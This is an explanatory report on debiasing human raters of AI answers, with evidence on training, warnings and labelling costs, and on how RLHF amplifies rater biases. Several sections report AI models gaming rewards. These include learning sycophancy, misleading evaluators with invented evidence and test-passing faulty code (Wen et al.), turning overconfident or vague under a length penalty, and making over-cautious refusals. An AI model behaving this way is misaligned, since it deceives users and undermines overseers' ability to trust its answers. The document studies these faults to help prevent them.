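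A timed delay is the simplest method to build but has the weakest evidence behind it. If a project uses one, the delay should probably come before the answers appear, because a rater who has already seen them could spend the time rereading answer A's confident explanation.

Trials of these steps should include a control group that waits just as long with nothing to do. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether an improvement came from the extra time or the check itself.

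### The cost of an extra minute

Adding 60 seconds to each of 100,000 labels takes about 1,667 more hours of rater time. At £12.50 an hour, the rate Ghosh and colleagues paid, this costs about £20,800, excluding software and supervision.

In Isler and Yilmaz's experiment, writing a reason for each answer added about a minute per question and raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points. If raters improved as much, the project would gain 6,000 correct labels at about £3.50 each. That is probably optimistic, because the experiment used only questions with a tempting wrong answer. If accuracy rose by 1 point, each additional correct label would cost about £21.

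The project could instead spend the £20,800 on more labels, which would pay for another 25,000 if an ordinary label takes four minutes. More labels reduce only random error, so the extra minute is a better use of the money mainly if it corrects errors that raters share.

Limiting the step to pairs whose answers disagree on a checkable claim would make it cheaper. If one pair in five has such a disagreement, the cost would fall to about £4,200. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only when the AI does not show high confidence. That rule may save effort in writing tasks, but in preference labelling it would skip the confident errors that raters most need to check.

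### Facts and comfort

Extra time helps most when a confidently worded answer contains an error the rater can find, as in the price example. It is less likely to help if she doesn't know how to check the answer.

Comforting answers often contain nothing the rater can check. Suppose a user left a friend's wedding early after an argument about the seating and asks whether he did the right thing. One answer praises him for standing up for himself. The other says his anger is understandable but suggests calling the friend. The rater can't look up which answer is better, and a longer pause may just give her time to think of more reasons why he deserved support.

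Longer exposure to sycophantic advice does not necessarily make people more critical of it. In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants still rated such advice higher after eight rounds, though nobody had asked them to reflect.

For the wedding question, having the rater write her own advice first might help more than having her wait. If she has written "call your friend", she may notice that the flattering answer never mentions the friend's feelings. But if she sympathises with the user from the start, she may write much the same flattering advice.

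## Training judges and warning them

An hour of training can make people less prone to common biases for two months or more, especially if they practise and see their own mistakes. In controlled trials, however, the average benefit is small, and a three-hour course on ten biases did not reduce overconfidence. Warnings take less effort but seem to help less. In a test with 2,610 people, a warning that a chatbot might flatter them slightly lowered their opinion of it but did not clearly change how they saw their own conduct. Because a preference label records an opinion of an answer, such a warning might still help raters a little even if it fails to protect users.

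### A game and a video

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Carey Morewedge and colleagues compared two ways of teaching people about bias. The agency behind the US intelligence forecasting tournament paid for the work and chose six biases that affect intelligence analysts. The first experiment covered three of them:

- confirmation bias, or looking for and interpreting evidence in ways that support what one already thinks
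- the fundamental attribution error, or explaining people's behaviour by their character when their circumstances explain it better
- the bias blind spot, or believing that one is less biased than one's peers.

The second experiment covered anchoring, projection (assuming that others think and feel as one does) and overreliance on representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks).

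The researchers randomly assigned people to watch a video or play a computer game. In the video, which lasted about 30 minutes, a narrator defined each bias, actors demonstrated it, and the narrator suggested ways to avoid it. The game took about an hour. Players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions meant to elicit each bias. After each of three levels, they learned how biased their decisions had been and practised on new problems with immediate feedback.

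In one type of problem, a cake turned out well after the cook replaced three of the usual ingredients. The player has to find out whether using honey instead of sugar made the difference. Going back to sugar and keeping the other two changes is a better test than baking another cake with honey, which is what many people would do.

People took a test of each bias before the training, immediately after it, and again 8 weeks later in the first experiment or 12 weeks later in the second. In total, 481 people completed the training and 388 of them took the final test.

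| Training | Fall in bias straight after | Fall in bias 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% |
| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% |

The game worked better than the video in the first experiment. Its advantage was smaller in the second, where the two reduced anchoring equally well. The game also reduced forms of confirmation bias that it had not covered, both immediately (d = 0.79) and two months later (d = 0.65).

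The video was better at teaching people to recognise biases. In the first experiment, it raised the average score on a test of identifying biases from 35 to 69 out of 100, while the game raised it from 36 to 59. Two months later the groups scored about the same. People who can name a bias are therefore not necessarily better at avoiding it, and a labelling project that uses a quiz on biases to compare training courses could choose the less effective one.

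The researchers suggest that the game's personal feedback and practice made the difference. But the game also lasted twice as long and taught rules of logic and statistics, so the experiments can't show which part mattered. The experiments also had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test for the second or third time, although this would not explain why the game did better than the video.

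### A business case with no mention of bias

People may avoid a bias in the laboratory only because they know someone is looking for it. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the game still helped when nobody mentioned bias. Business students in Paris spent 80 to 100 minutes playing the game from the first experiment. In a separate class, a different teacher gave them a business case to solve, and nobody told them it was connected to the game.

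The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race on a cold day. The story and the possible winnings favour racing. One graph shows the temperatures at which the engine has failed, and by itself it looks inconclusive. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the temperatures of races without a failure. Students who compare the two can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold.

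Of the 108 students who had not yet trained, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. The paper's abstract reports a 29% reduction in the likelihood of this choice, but these percentages give a reduction of 19%. The benefit did not fade significantly with time. Of the students who had trained at most 11 days earlier, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had trained six or seven weeks earlier.

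The students chose their own training dates, so better decision makers might have signed up earlier. Trained students did score higher on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers, though the training itself could have caused this. The result held when the researchers adjusted for these scores and for grades. It also held among the 50 students who trained within a day of the case, who were probably more alike. Of these, 50.0% of those already trained chose to race, compared with 85.7% of those not yet trained.

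Withdrawing from the race was both the correct choice and the cautious one, so students may have chosen it because the training made them more cautious in general. The training did make them less confident in their decisions, but Sellier and her co-authors found that confidence did not account for the result. A second case, in which the graphs showed that it was safe to race, would have tested for general caution more directly. For the same reason, a trial with raters needs to include some confident answers that are right.

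The students also explained their decisions. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained ones (an average of 1.45, against 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. The training may have made them less inclined to gather support for a first impression. If so, it could help raters who struggle to think of objections to an answer they like. But the students may have made up their reasons after deciding, as some workers seem to have done in Wu's experiment with swapped answers.

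### Smaller effects in controlled trials

Results across the field are more modest. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials of debiasing training for students, with 10,941 participants. In the 41 studies that allowed the main comparison, trained students were less likely to commit biases than control groups, with an average effect of g = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen trained student would be less biased than a randomly chosen untrained one about 57% of the time.

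Even this figure may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues judged that every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and they saw some sign that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. They also left open whether the benefits extend beyond the classroom.

The game's effects look much larger (an overall d of 1.68 immediately after training in the first experiment and 1.11 two months later), but they compare people with their own earlier scores, whereas the trials compare trained people with untrained ones. The Paris study allows a fairer comparison. Some of its students also took tests of two other biases that the game covers, and trained students did better than untrained ones on both the bias blind spot (d = 0.50) and a measure of the fundamental attribution error (d = 0.63). The difference in the racing decision converts to a d of about 0.33, close to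 the average in the trials.

Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, gave 100 Hungarian students a three-hour course on ten biases, including overconfidence, and compared them with 54 untrained students. For some of the biases, students heard an explanation, an example and advice on avoiding the error. For the others, they compared stories that looked different but contained the same error, and worked out what the stories had in common. They then recalled or imagined similar situations in their own lives and planned what to do about them. The students took the course in two groups, and each group used the comparison method for the biases that the other group learned through explanation.

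Four weeks later, the researchers tested students on nine of the biases. Students had improved only on a group of four statistical errors, such as trusting a small sample as much as a large one. On these errors, only those who had compared stories did significantly better than untrained students. Explanation and advice alone had no significant effect on any of the biases, and neither method reduced overconfidence.

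The test was too coarse to detect modest improvements, because it had only one problem for most of the biases. With about 50 people in each group, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points on a single right-or-wrong question could easily be due to chance. The result is still discouraging for anyone hoping to correct many biases in raters with a slide presentation, but it is more encouraging for training against errors that follow a clear rule. A rater who has learned about small samples might notice that an answer draws a confident conclusion from a study of 12 people.

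### Training people to follow a labelling rule

The studies so far tested people's own reasoning. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, came closer to labelling by training people to give preference labels according to a stated rule. They used a simple computer game played on a grid, in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. People learned these values, then compared pairs of short routes through the game.

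There are at least two sensible ways to compare routes. One is to add up the points that the vehicle collects along the way, which the researchers call partial return. The other, called regret, measures how far the route falls short of the best possible play:

regret = best total from the start − (points collected + best total from where the route ends)

Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal, so the best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. On Route A, the vehicle makes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin. On Route B, it makes three moves towards the goal.

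| Route | Points collected | Best total from where it ends | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, away from the goal with a coin | −2 | 41 | 5 |
| B, towards the goal | −3 | 47 | 0 |

Route A collects more points, but route B is the better decision. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time if they compare points collected, but less than 1% of the time if they compare regret. A developer who assumes they compare one when they compare the other will misread the labels.

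The researchers taught one group of ten people to calculate points collected and another ten to calculate regret. Each group saw a worked example, practised with feedback and then labelled 50 pairs. Both groups followed the rule they had been taught more closely than a third group that had learned only how the game worked. The point values were the same for every group, so the labels depended on what people had learned to compare as well as on what they valued.

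Better compliance did not always produce a better reward model. Reward models trained on the regret group's labels led to good play more often than those trained on the control group's labels. Models trained on the points group's labels did comparatively badly, which the researchers attribute to a technical limit on what can be inferred from such labels about the values behind them.

They then tested whether the training carried over to a second game, in which a spaceship travels to Earth. People trained to judge by points collected still followed their rule more closely than an untrained group. People trained to judge by regret did not, perhaps because calculating it in an unfamiliar game tired them. Untrained people already followed the regret rule fairly closely, which also left less room to improve.

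Changing the question was easier but had less effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" made labels depend slightly more on points collected. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to encourage a third rule significantly moved people towards judging by regret instead. A project that rewords its question should therefore check how the new wording affects raters' labels.

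Comforting answers involve a similar choice between the immediate result and the quality of the decision. Praise for a bad plan makes the user feel better now, much as the coin adds a point on a route that leads away from the goal. Raters might reward empty comfort less often if a project taught them to judge how an answer will affect the user later.

Conversations are much harder to judge than routes on a grid. The people in these experiments knew what everything on the grid was worth and could calculate the right label under their rule. Raters of conversations have no formula for how many points to take off for a false claim about vaccines or add for sympathy after a death. They can also be swayed by flattery or a confident tone, which the routes didn't have. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that most preference training for language models treats an answer as a single step, which removes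 the difference between the rules they compared. The groups were also tiny, and the statistical tests compared individual labels, so they may overstate how well the result would hold for other people.

### Short lessons about AI

A project could instead teach raters about the faults of AI models, though students often know about them already. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who knew that AI could be wrong but relied on it anyway, some of them under deadlines that left them little choice.

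Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short text on 36 Estonian high-school students. Nineteen of them spent about four minutes reading how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it sensibly. The other 17 read only a brief introduction. All 36 then worked through eight maths puzzles, each with a suggestion from ChatGPT. Half of the suggestions were wrong.

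| Response to ChatGPT's suggestion | Brief introduction | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong suggestion | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Ignored a correct suggestion | 19.1% | 36.8% |

Only the increase in ignored correct suggestions was statistically significant. Overall, students who had read the full text made the right decision 57% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Reading the full text seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also ignored more correct ones, so extra time may have had a similar effect.

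The study had so few students that the text could have reduced the acceptance of wrong suggestions by as much as 27 percentage points, or increased it by as much as 13. Students who read the text also didn't feel significantly better informed about ChatGPT's limitations, so the text may have explained them poorly. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which a short text reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, though the advice came from simulated AI systems. Longer teaching may work better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), an AI literacy programme improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task.

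Training can also target sycophancy. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, asked 60 people to rank items by their usefulness for survival in an emergency, discuss the ranking with GPT-4o and then submit a final version. Halfway through, everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing clear prompts, while the other learned to keep their own assumptions out of prompts and ask for criticism and evidence.

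The sycophancy lessons made the AI less likely to put a user's wrong choices in the same positions as the user had. But the AI repeated wrong choices just as often overall, and the final rankings were no more accurate. The experiment can't show whether knowing about sycophancy helps, because both groups had watched the same video. The lessons taught people to get better answers from an AI, whereas most raters judge answers to prompts someone else wrote.

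### A warning above the chat

Judges can be warned without being trained. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict for eight rounds with the same kind of sycophantic chatbot that Cheng and colleagues used in their live-chat experiment. One group saw no warning, and the others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout. The mildest said only that the chatbot was AI and not human. The second added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The strongest also said that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

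The mildest banner had no detectable effect on any outcome. The table shows the effects of the other two banners as d values, compared with no warning.

| What people reported | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
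| Quality of its responses | No effect reported | −0.14 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Wish to make amends | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

People thought slightly less of the chatbot, but its advice seems to have influenced them about as much as before. The researchers decided in advance that an effect smaller than 0.15 would not matter. For the strongest warning, the results rule out an increase of that size in people's wish to make amends, but not a reduction of up to 0.20 in how right they felt, so the warning could have had a small benefit that the study missed.

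One of three possible reasons Ibrahim and colleagues offer for the gap is that a warning may affect what people think of a chatbot when they stop to evaluate it, while flattery works by making them feel understood and cared for. Neither warning significantly reduced that feeling. In earlier research, flattery between people still affected behaviour when they recognised it as insincere, which fits this explanation.

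People may also have thought the warning didn't apply to them. Many accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them, and a generic banner does little to change their minds.

The last suggestion is that a warning makes people wrongly feel that they understand the system, so they rely on it more. The evidence for this is weaker. In one of the two studies the researchers cite, by Puppart and Aru, students who had read about ChatGPT relied less on its correct suggestions and no more on its wrong ones.

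### Warning raters

The users in this experiment had to evaluate a chatbot and also decide what to think of their own conduct, whereas a rater only has to evaluate. The warnings didn't change how users saw their conflicts, but the strongest one did lower the perceived quality of the responses, which is the measure closest to a preference label. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether warned raters would give better labels.

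The drop in quality ratings doesn't show whether a warning would change preference labels either, because a label compares two answers. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, as in Chatbot Arena (a score advantage of 0.36). If a warning lowers both answers' scores by 0.2, the difference and the labels stay the same. If it lowers only the agreeable answer's score by 0.2, raters choose that answer 54% of the time. Everyone in the experiment talked to the same sycophantic chatbot, so we don't know whether the warning would also have lowered ratings of an honest one.

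Even in the best case, the improvement would probably be modest. In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, users rated sycophantic advice 0.46 points higher than critical advice on a seven-point scale. If the standard deviation is about 1.5 points, the strongest warning lowered ratings by about 0.2 points, which would leave more than half of that gap.

A paid rater might respond better than a user, because the flattery is aimed at someone else. She could still believe that flattery sways only other raters. The game in the first experiment showed players how biased their own decisions had been, and it reduced this bias blind spot for at least two months (d = 0.89). A project could similarly tell a rater that she chose the flattering answer in seven of ten pairs where it endorsed a mistake. Such feedback might matter most for confident raters. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that,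 among crowdworkers who judged whether statements were true, highly self-confident workers tended to be more biased.

Warnings about false confidence might work better than warnings about flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues note that fact-checkers' warnings have reduced belief in false content, and they expect flattery to be harder to discount because it concerns people's view of themselves. But fact-checkers warn about particular claims they have checked. A general reminder that AI answers can sound too confident does not identify which of two answers is wrong, so a rater might distrust the correct one too, as the Estonian students did.

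There is little evidence on reminders for crowdworkers, and no published trial appears to have tested one on people who compare AI answers. Some researchers prefer to warn task designers. The *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021) describe a 12-item checklist that helps designers identify which biases may affect workers in a particular task, so that they can measure or reduce those biases.

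### A practice session for raters

The more successful parts of these studies could fit into an hour of rater training. The rater would first label 20 pairs without any mention of bias. The confident or comforting answer would be worse in some pairs and better in others. She would then see her results for each type of pair.

Next, she would compare examples from different subjects, as the Hungarian students did. One answer might state a wrong boiling point with complete certainty, and another a wrong court deadline. She would work out what the two answers have in common and what would have exposed the errors, such as the lack of a checkable source. A third example would be just as confident but correct.

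She would then practise on new pairs and learn after each one whether she was right. To measure the benefit, the project could add similar pairs to her ordinary work weeks later without telling her, much as the teacher in Paris set the racing case. A randomly chosen group of raters should receive their training only after this test, since neither the original game experiments nor the Paris study had a randomly assigned untrained group.

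The running cost of the training would be low. Training 100 raters for an hour at £12.50 each costs £1,250 in pay. If each rater then labels 1,000 pairs, the training adds less than four seconds per label. Writing the practice pairs would cost more, and the cost per label would rise if raters left after a few days.

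## How much of a correction survives training

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in a model, so halving a bias in the labels may not halve it in the model. Training can also produce answers that mislead raters whom ordinary answers would not fool. A developer can correct the reward model as well as the labels, but correcting one fault may push the model towards another. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and experiments with small models. Nobody appears to have tracked how debiasing raters affects a finished language model trained on their labels.

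### From a slight preference to a strong habit

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how a preference for agreement passes from raters to a model. It studies answers that endorse a user's false belief, but the same arithmetic applies to unwarranted reassurance.

Suppose raters choose a reassuring answer over a more accurate one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model learns a score gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Let w be the weight of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point in the last step of training. The ideal result of that step multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/w) and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With only two kinds of answer, this gives:

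odds after training = odds before training × e^(gap/w)

A model that starts at even odds and trains with a weight of 0.1 ends at odds of about 7.4 to 1, so it gives the reassuring answer 88% of the time. If better labelling halves the raters' excess over 50%, from 55% to 52.5%, the gap falls to 0.10 and the model still gives the reassuring answer 73% of the time. The table shows how much these results depend on the weight.

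| Raters choose the reassuring answer | Score gap | Model, weight 1 | Model, weight 0.1 | Model, weight 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 73% | 99% |
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 88% |

The model reproduces the raters' percentages when the weight is 1, but a weight of 0.02 turns even a one-percentage-point bias into a strong tendency.

These figures assume that all answers of one kind have the same score, that the reward model learns the raters' preferences perfectly, and that training reaches the ideal balance between score and penalty. Real training may stop well before reaching that balance. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used a penalty weight of 0.02 but trained for only 600 steps. The effect of a given weight also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score is equivalent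 to halving the weight.

The effect also depends on how often the model gives the reassuring answer before training. If it starts at 10%, training with a weight of 0.1 raises this to 45% with the original labels and 23% with the improved ones, so halving the raters' bias removes more than half of the increase. The same labels can increase sycophancy more on questions where the model's answers vary than on questions where it already corrects users almost every time.

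### Which answers training favours

An average preference can hide the answers that cause the trouble. Suppose nine in ten sycophantic answers are subtle, and raters prefer them to a correction 55% of the time. The other one in ten is blatant, and raters choose it only 10% of the time. The average score gap is then slightly negative:

0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = −0.04

Very light training would make sycophancy slightly less common. But with a penalty weight of 0.1, a model that starts out sycophantic half the time ends up sycophantic 87% of the time, because training nearly eliminates blatantly sycophantic answers and makes subtle ones much more common. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, a few high-scoring answers can reverse the effect of training as it gets stronger. Teaching raters to reject obvious flattery could therefore improve the average label considerably but barely improve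 the final model.

Some developers instead use the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several candidate answers, so only the ranking of the candidates matters. Suppose reassuring and accurate answers are equally common, and every reassuring answer scores slightly above every accurate one. With four candidates, the user sees a reassuring answer unless all four are accurate, which happens one time in 16. The user therefore sees a reassuring answer 94% of the time, whether raters preferred reassuring answers 55% or 52.5% of the time. Real scores overlap, so a smaller gap in scores would usually reduce that share somewhat.

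Reward models favour agreement with the user on only some questions. Shapira and her co-authors took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. A labelling project would gain most from finding the kinds of question on which its raters favour sycophantic answers, since stronger training helps on the others.

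The choice of raters may also matter. A rater who shares a user's misconception may choose the answer that endorses it simply because she believes it too. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also label the answers, but they did not test this.

### Answers optimised to convince

The arithmetic so far treats the raters' preferences as fixed, but training changes the answers that raters see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared how well people could judge a model's answers before and after the model was trained with RLHF. In one task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which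 answer was right, with access to the story. In another task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked.

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' errors, before | Evaluators' errors, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
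| Story questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the models' answers hardly more correct, but evaluators approved them more often. With the first reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. Neither financial incentives nor effort prevented these errors. On the story questions, evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

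Training seems to have removed the clues that evaluators relied on. The original model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing, in one case including detailed economic statistics. Some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. Asking raters to consider the opposite might help less with such answers, because there would be fewer visible faults to find.

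#### A challenge to the experiment

The training set-up has since been seriously criticised. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the story, so they could reward a plausible argument but had no way to check it. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each story, which in 86% to 88% of cases was too little to settle the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and may have learned to give convincing answers instead.

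Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward model, using a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. To help separate the effects of these changes, they repeated the new set-up but, as in the original, gave the language model only the shortened stories and the reward model none. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full stories therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, while the original decline may have depended on the older model or the way it was prompted.

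*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, was published with a reply in which the original team defends the design. The team argues that real raters often don't have time to check a long document, and that many companies shorten their training texts to save computing power. It accepts that leading laboratories may be able to avoid this.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading. It does not overturn the human results for the answers people judged, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also did not rerun the reward model behind the rise to 58.5%, although it lacked the same information. The experiment is best read as a warning about labels that nobody can check. If raters cannot tell whether a claim is true, a more persuasive claim can earn the same reward as a more accurate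 one. A project that debiases its raters should therefore test them again on answers from the newly trained model, since they may not judge these as well as they judged the old ones.

### When one correction feeds another fault

After one bias is removed, training still favours other easy ways to score well. Lamparth and colleagues call the result reward bias substitution. They trained a small language model using an unchanged reward model, but subtracted a penalty from its score for each token in the answer. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels.

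| Measure after training | No length penalty | Medium penalty | Large penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Correct on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty did what its designers intended, but it also made the model more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Sycophancy did not change significantly. Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy about where they had started. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have missed the problem. The likely reason for it is that hedging takes words and, according to earlier research, reward models tend to give lower scores to hedged answers even when they are correct. Lamparth and colleagues did not test this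 explanation directly, and they used only one language model, one reward model and one set of prompts.

A penalty on confident wording could reward empty hedging in the same way. Suppose a reward model gives 1.0 to a confident correct answer, 0.8 to a confident wrong answer, and 0.5 to a vague answer. Subtracting 0.4 for confident wording lowers the correct answer to 0.6 and the wrong one to 0.4, so only the correct answer still scores above the vague one. Subtracting 0.6 lowers the correct answer to 0.4, below the vague one. The right penalty would vary by question because the gap between the scores of a good answer and an evasive one varies.

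Nobody has run this test on confident wording, but there are signs that training can reward vagueness. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of answers the top rating. On a test called Marketplace, the trained model also used more unverified claims, empty rhetoric, literally true but misleading statements, and weasel words, which are vague phrases that avoid a firm claim. A model can therefore become more evasive while also making more unverified claims. In another experiment, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, a length penalty left a model prone to over-cautious refusals.

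Raters could produce the same substitution without any change to the reward model. If a training course makes raters distrust certainty in general, the reward model will learn to favour hedged answers, including empty ones. Labelling guidelines should therefore count needless vagueness as a fault too.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The trained model writes answers that were not in the test, and the new fault may appear only in those. Their proof covers corrections to the scores, but they expect the problem to extend to changes in the data, which would include better labels. None of the 30 published methods they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend optimising at least two different starting models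 against the corrected reward and measuring accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers. A project that warns raters about false confidence should also measure vagueness.

### Correcting the reward

A developer can also change the reward instead of the labels. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. They choose the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the simple example with a 55% preference, that penalty equals the gap of 0.20, and a model that started at even odds stays there. The correction does not reduce the model's original level of sycophancy. They prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, theirs changes the trained model least, but they have not tested it in training. They cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced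 sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several candidates.

Another method removes information about the bias from the reward model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to guess a trait, such as which answer is longer or more sycophantic, from the reward model's internal state. The reward model is trained to predict raters' choices while making that guess difficult. The paper reports less bias and better general performance. But the method depends on how the developer labels the trait. If the label covers all agreement, the reward model could also lose the information it needs to prefer an answer that agrees with a user who is right.

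#### A rubric with visible weights

An ordinary reward model gives one score and no reasons. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, replaced it with a long list of separate scores. They started from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its model Claude, a statement of how the model should behave, and turned it into 329 items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. A language model scores each answer on the items, and the reward is a weighted sum:

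reward = weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + …

The experiments used 89 of the items. The researchers estimated the starting weights from rankings by AI judges guided by the constitution. For Google's Gemma 3, one of the three language models they tested, the weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages it. The researchers could see this weight and change its sign, whereas in an ordinary reward model the preference would have stayed hidden among millions of parameters.

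To score sycophancy, the grader compares the answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. If the substance differs, the opinion probably influenced the answer. This resembles the debiasing technique of considering the opposite, except that the grader can see the alternative instead of imagining it.

Gaebler and colleagues then penalised sycophancy and trained the models on the answers with the highest corrected scores. Each trained model rated pieces of writing from 1 to 5 after being told that the user liked or disliked them. The penalty substantially narrowed the difference between the two ratings in all three models. Training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the improvement carried over to arguments. Some difference remained, partly because the grader made mistakes.

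The rubric can also block a bias that nobody has noticed. In a second experiment, the researchers altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric can record that an answer treats men and women differently, but it has no item for which of them benefits, so the reward can learn little of the stereotype. This protection would not extend to confidence or comfort if the rubric scores them directly, because biased labels could give them the wrong weight, as happened with sycophancy. Gaebler and colleagues obtained similar results when they prevented undesirable items from receiving a positive weight.

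Separate items address empty hedging better than a single penalty on confidence because they let a developer penalise both overstated certainty and needless vagueness, just as the rubric scores harsh and soft feedback separately. But a model could still learn to score well through any fault missing from the list. The experiments selected from a fixed pool of candidates, which gives a model fewer chances to exploit the grader than continuous training does. The labels came from AI judges, so the method's effect on human raters' biases is untested.

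#### What better labels add

Corrections to the reward depend on a person or a program recognising the fault in each answer. Suppose a developer applies the 0.20 penalty from the first example, but the detector misses one sycophantic answer in five. Training then shifts the model towards the answers the detector misses. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the model ends up sycophantic 70% of the time, almost as often as if the developer had halved the raters' bias without correcting the reward.

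If the developer halves the raters' bias and also applies a penalty to match the smaller gap of 0.10, the same faulty detector leaves the model sycophantic 57% of the time. Better labels reduce what the model can gain from a sycophantic answer that the detector misses, so they remain useful even when a developer plans to correct the reward.
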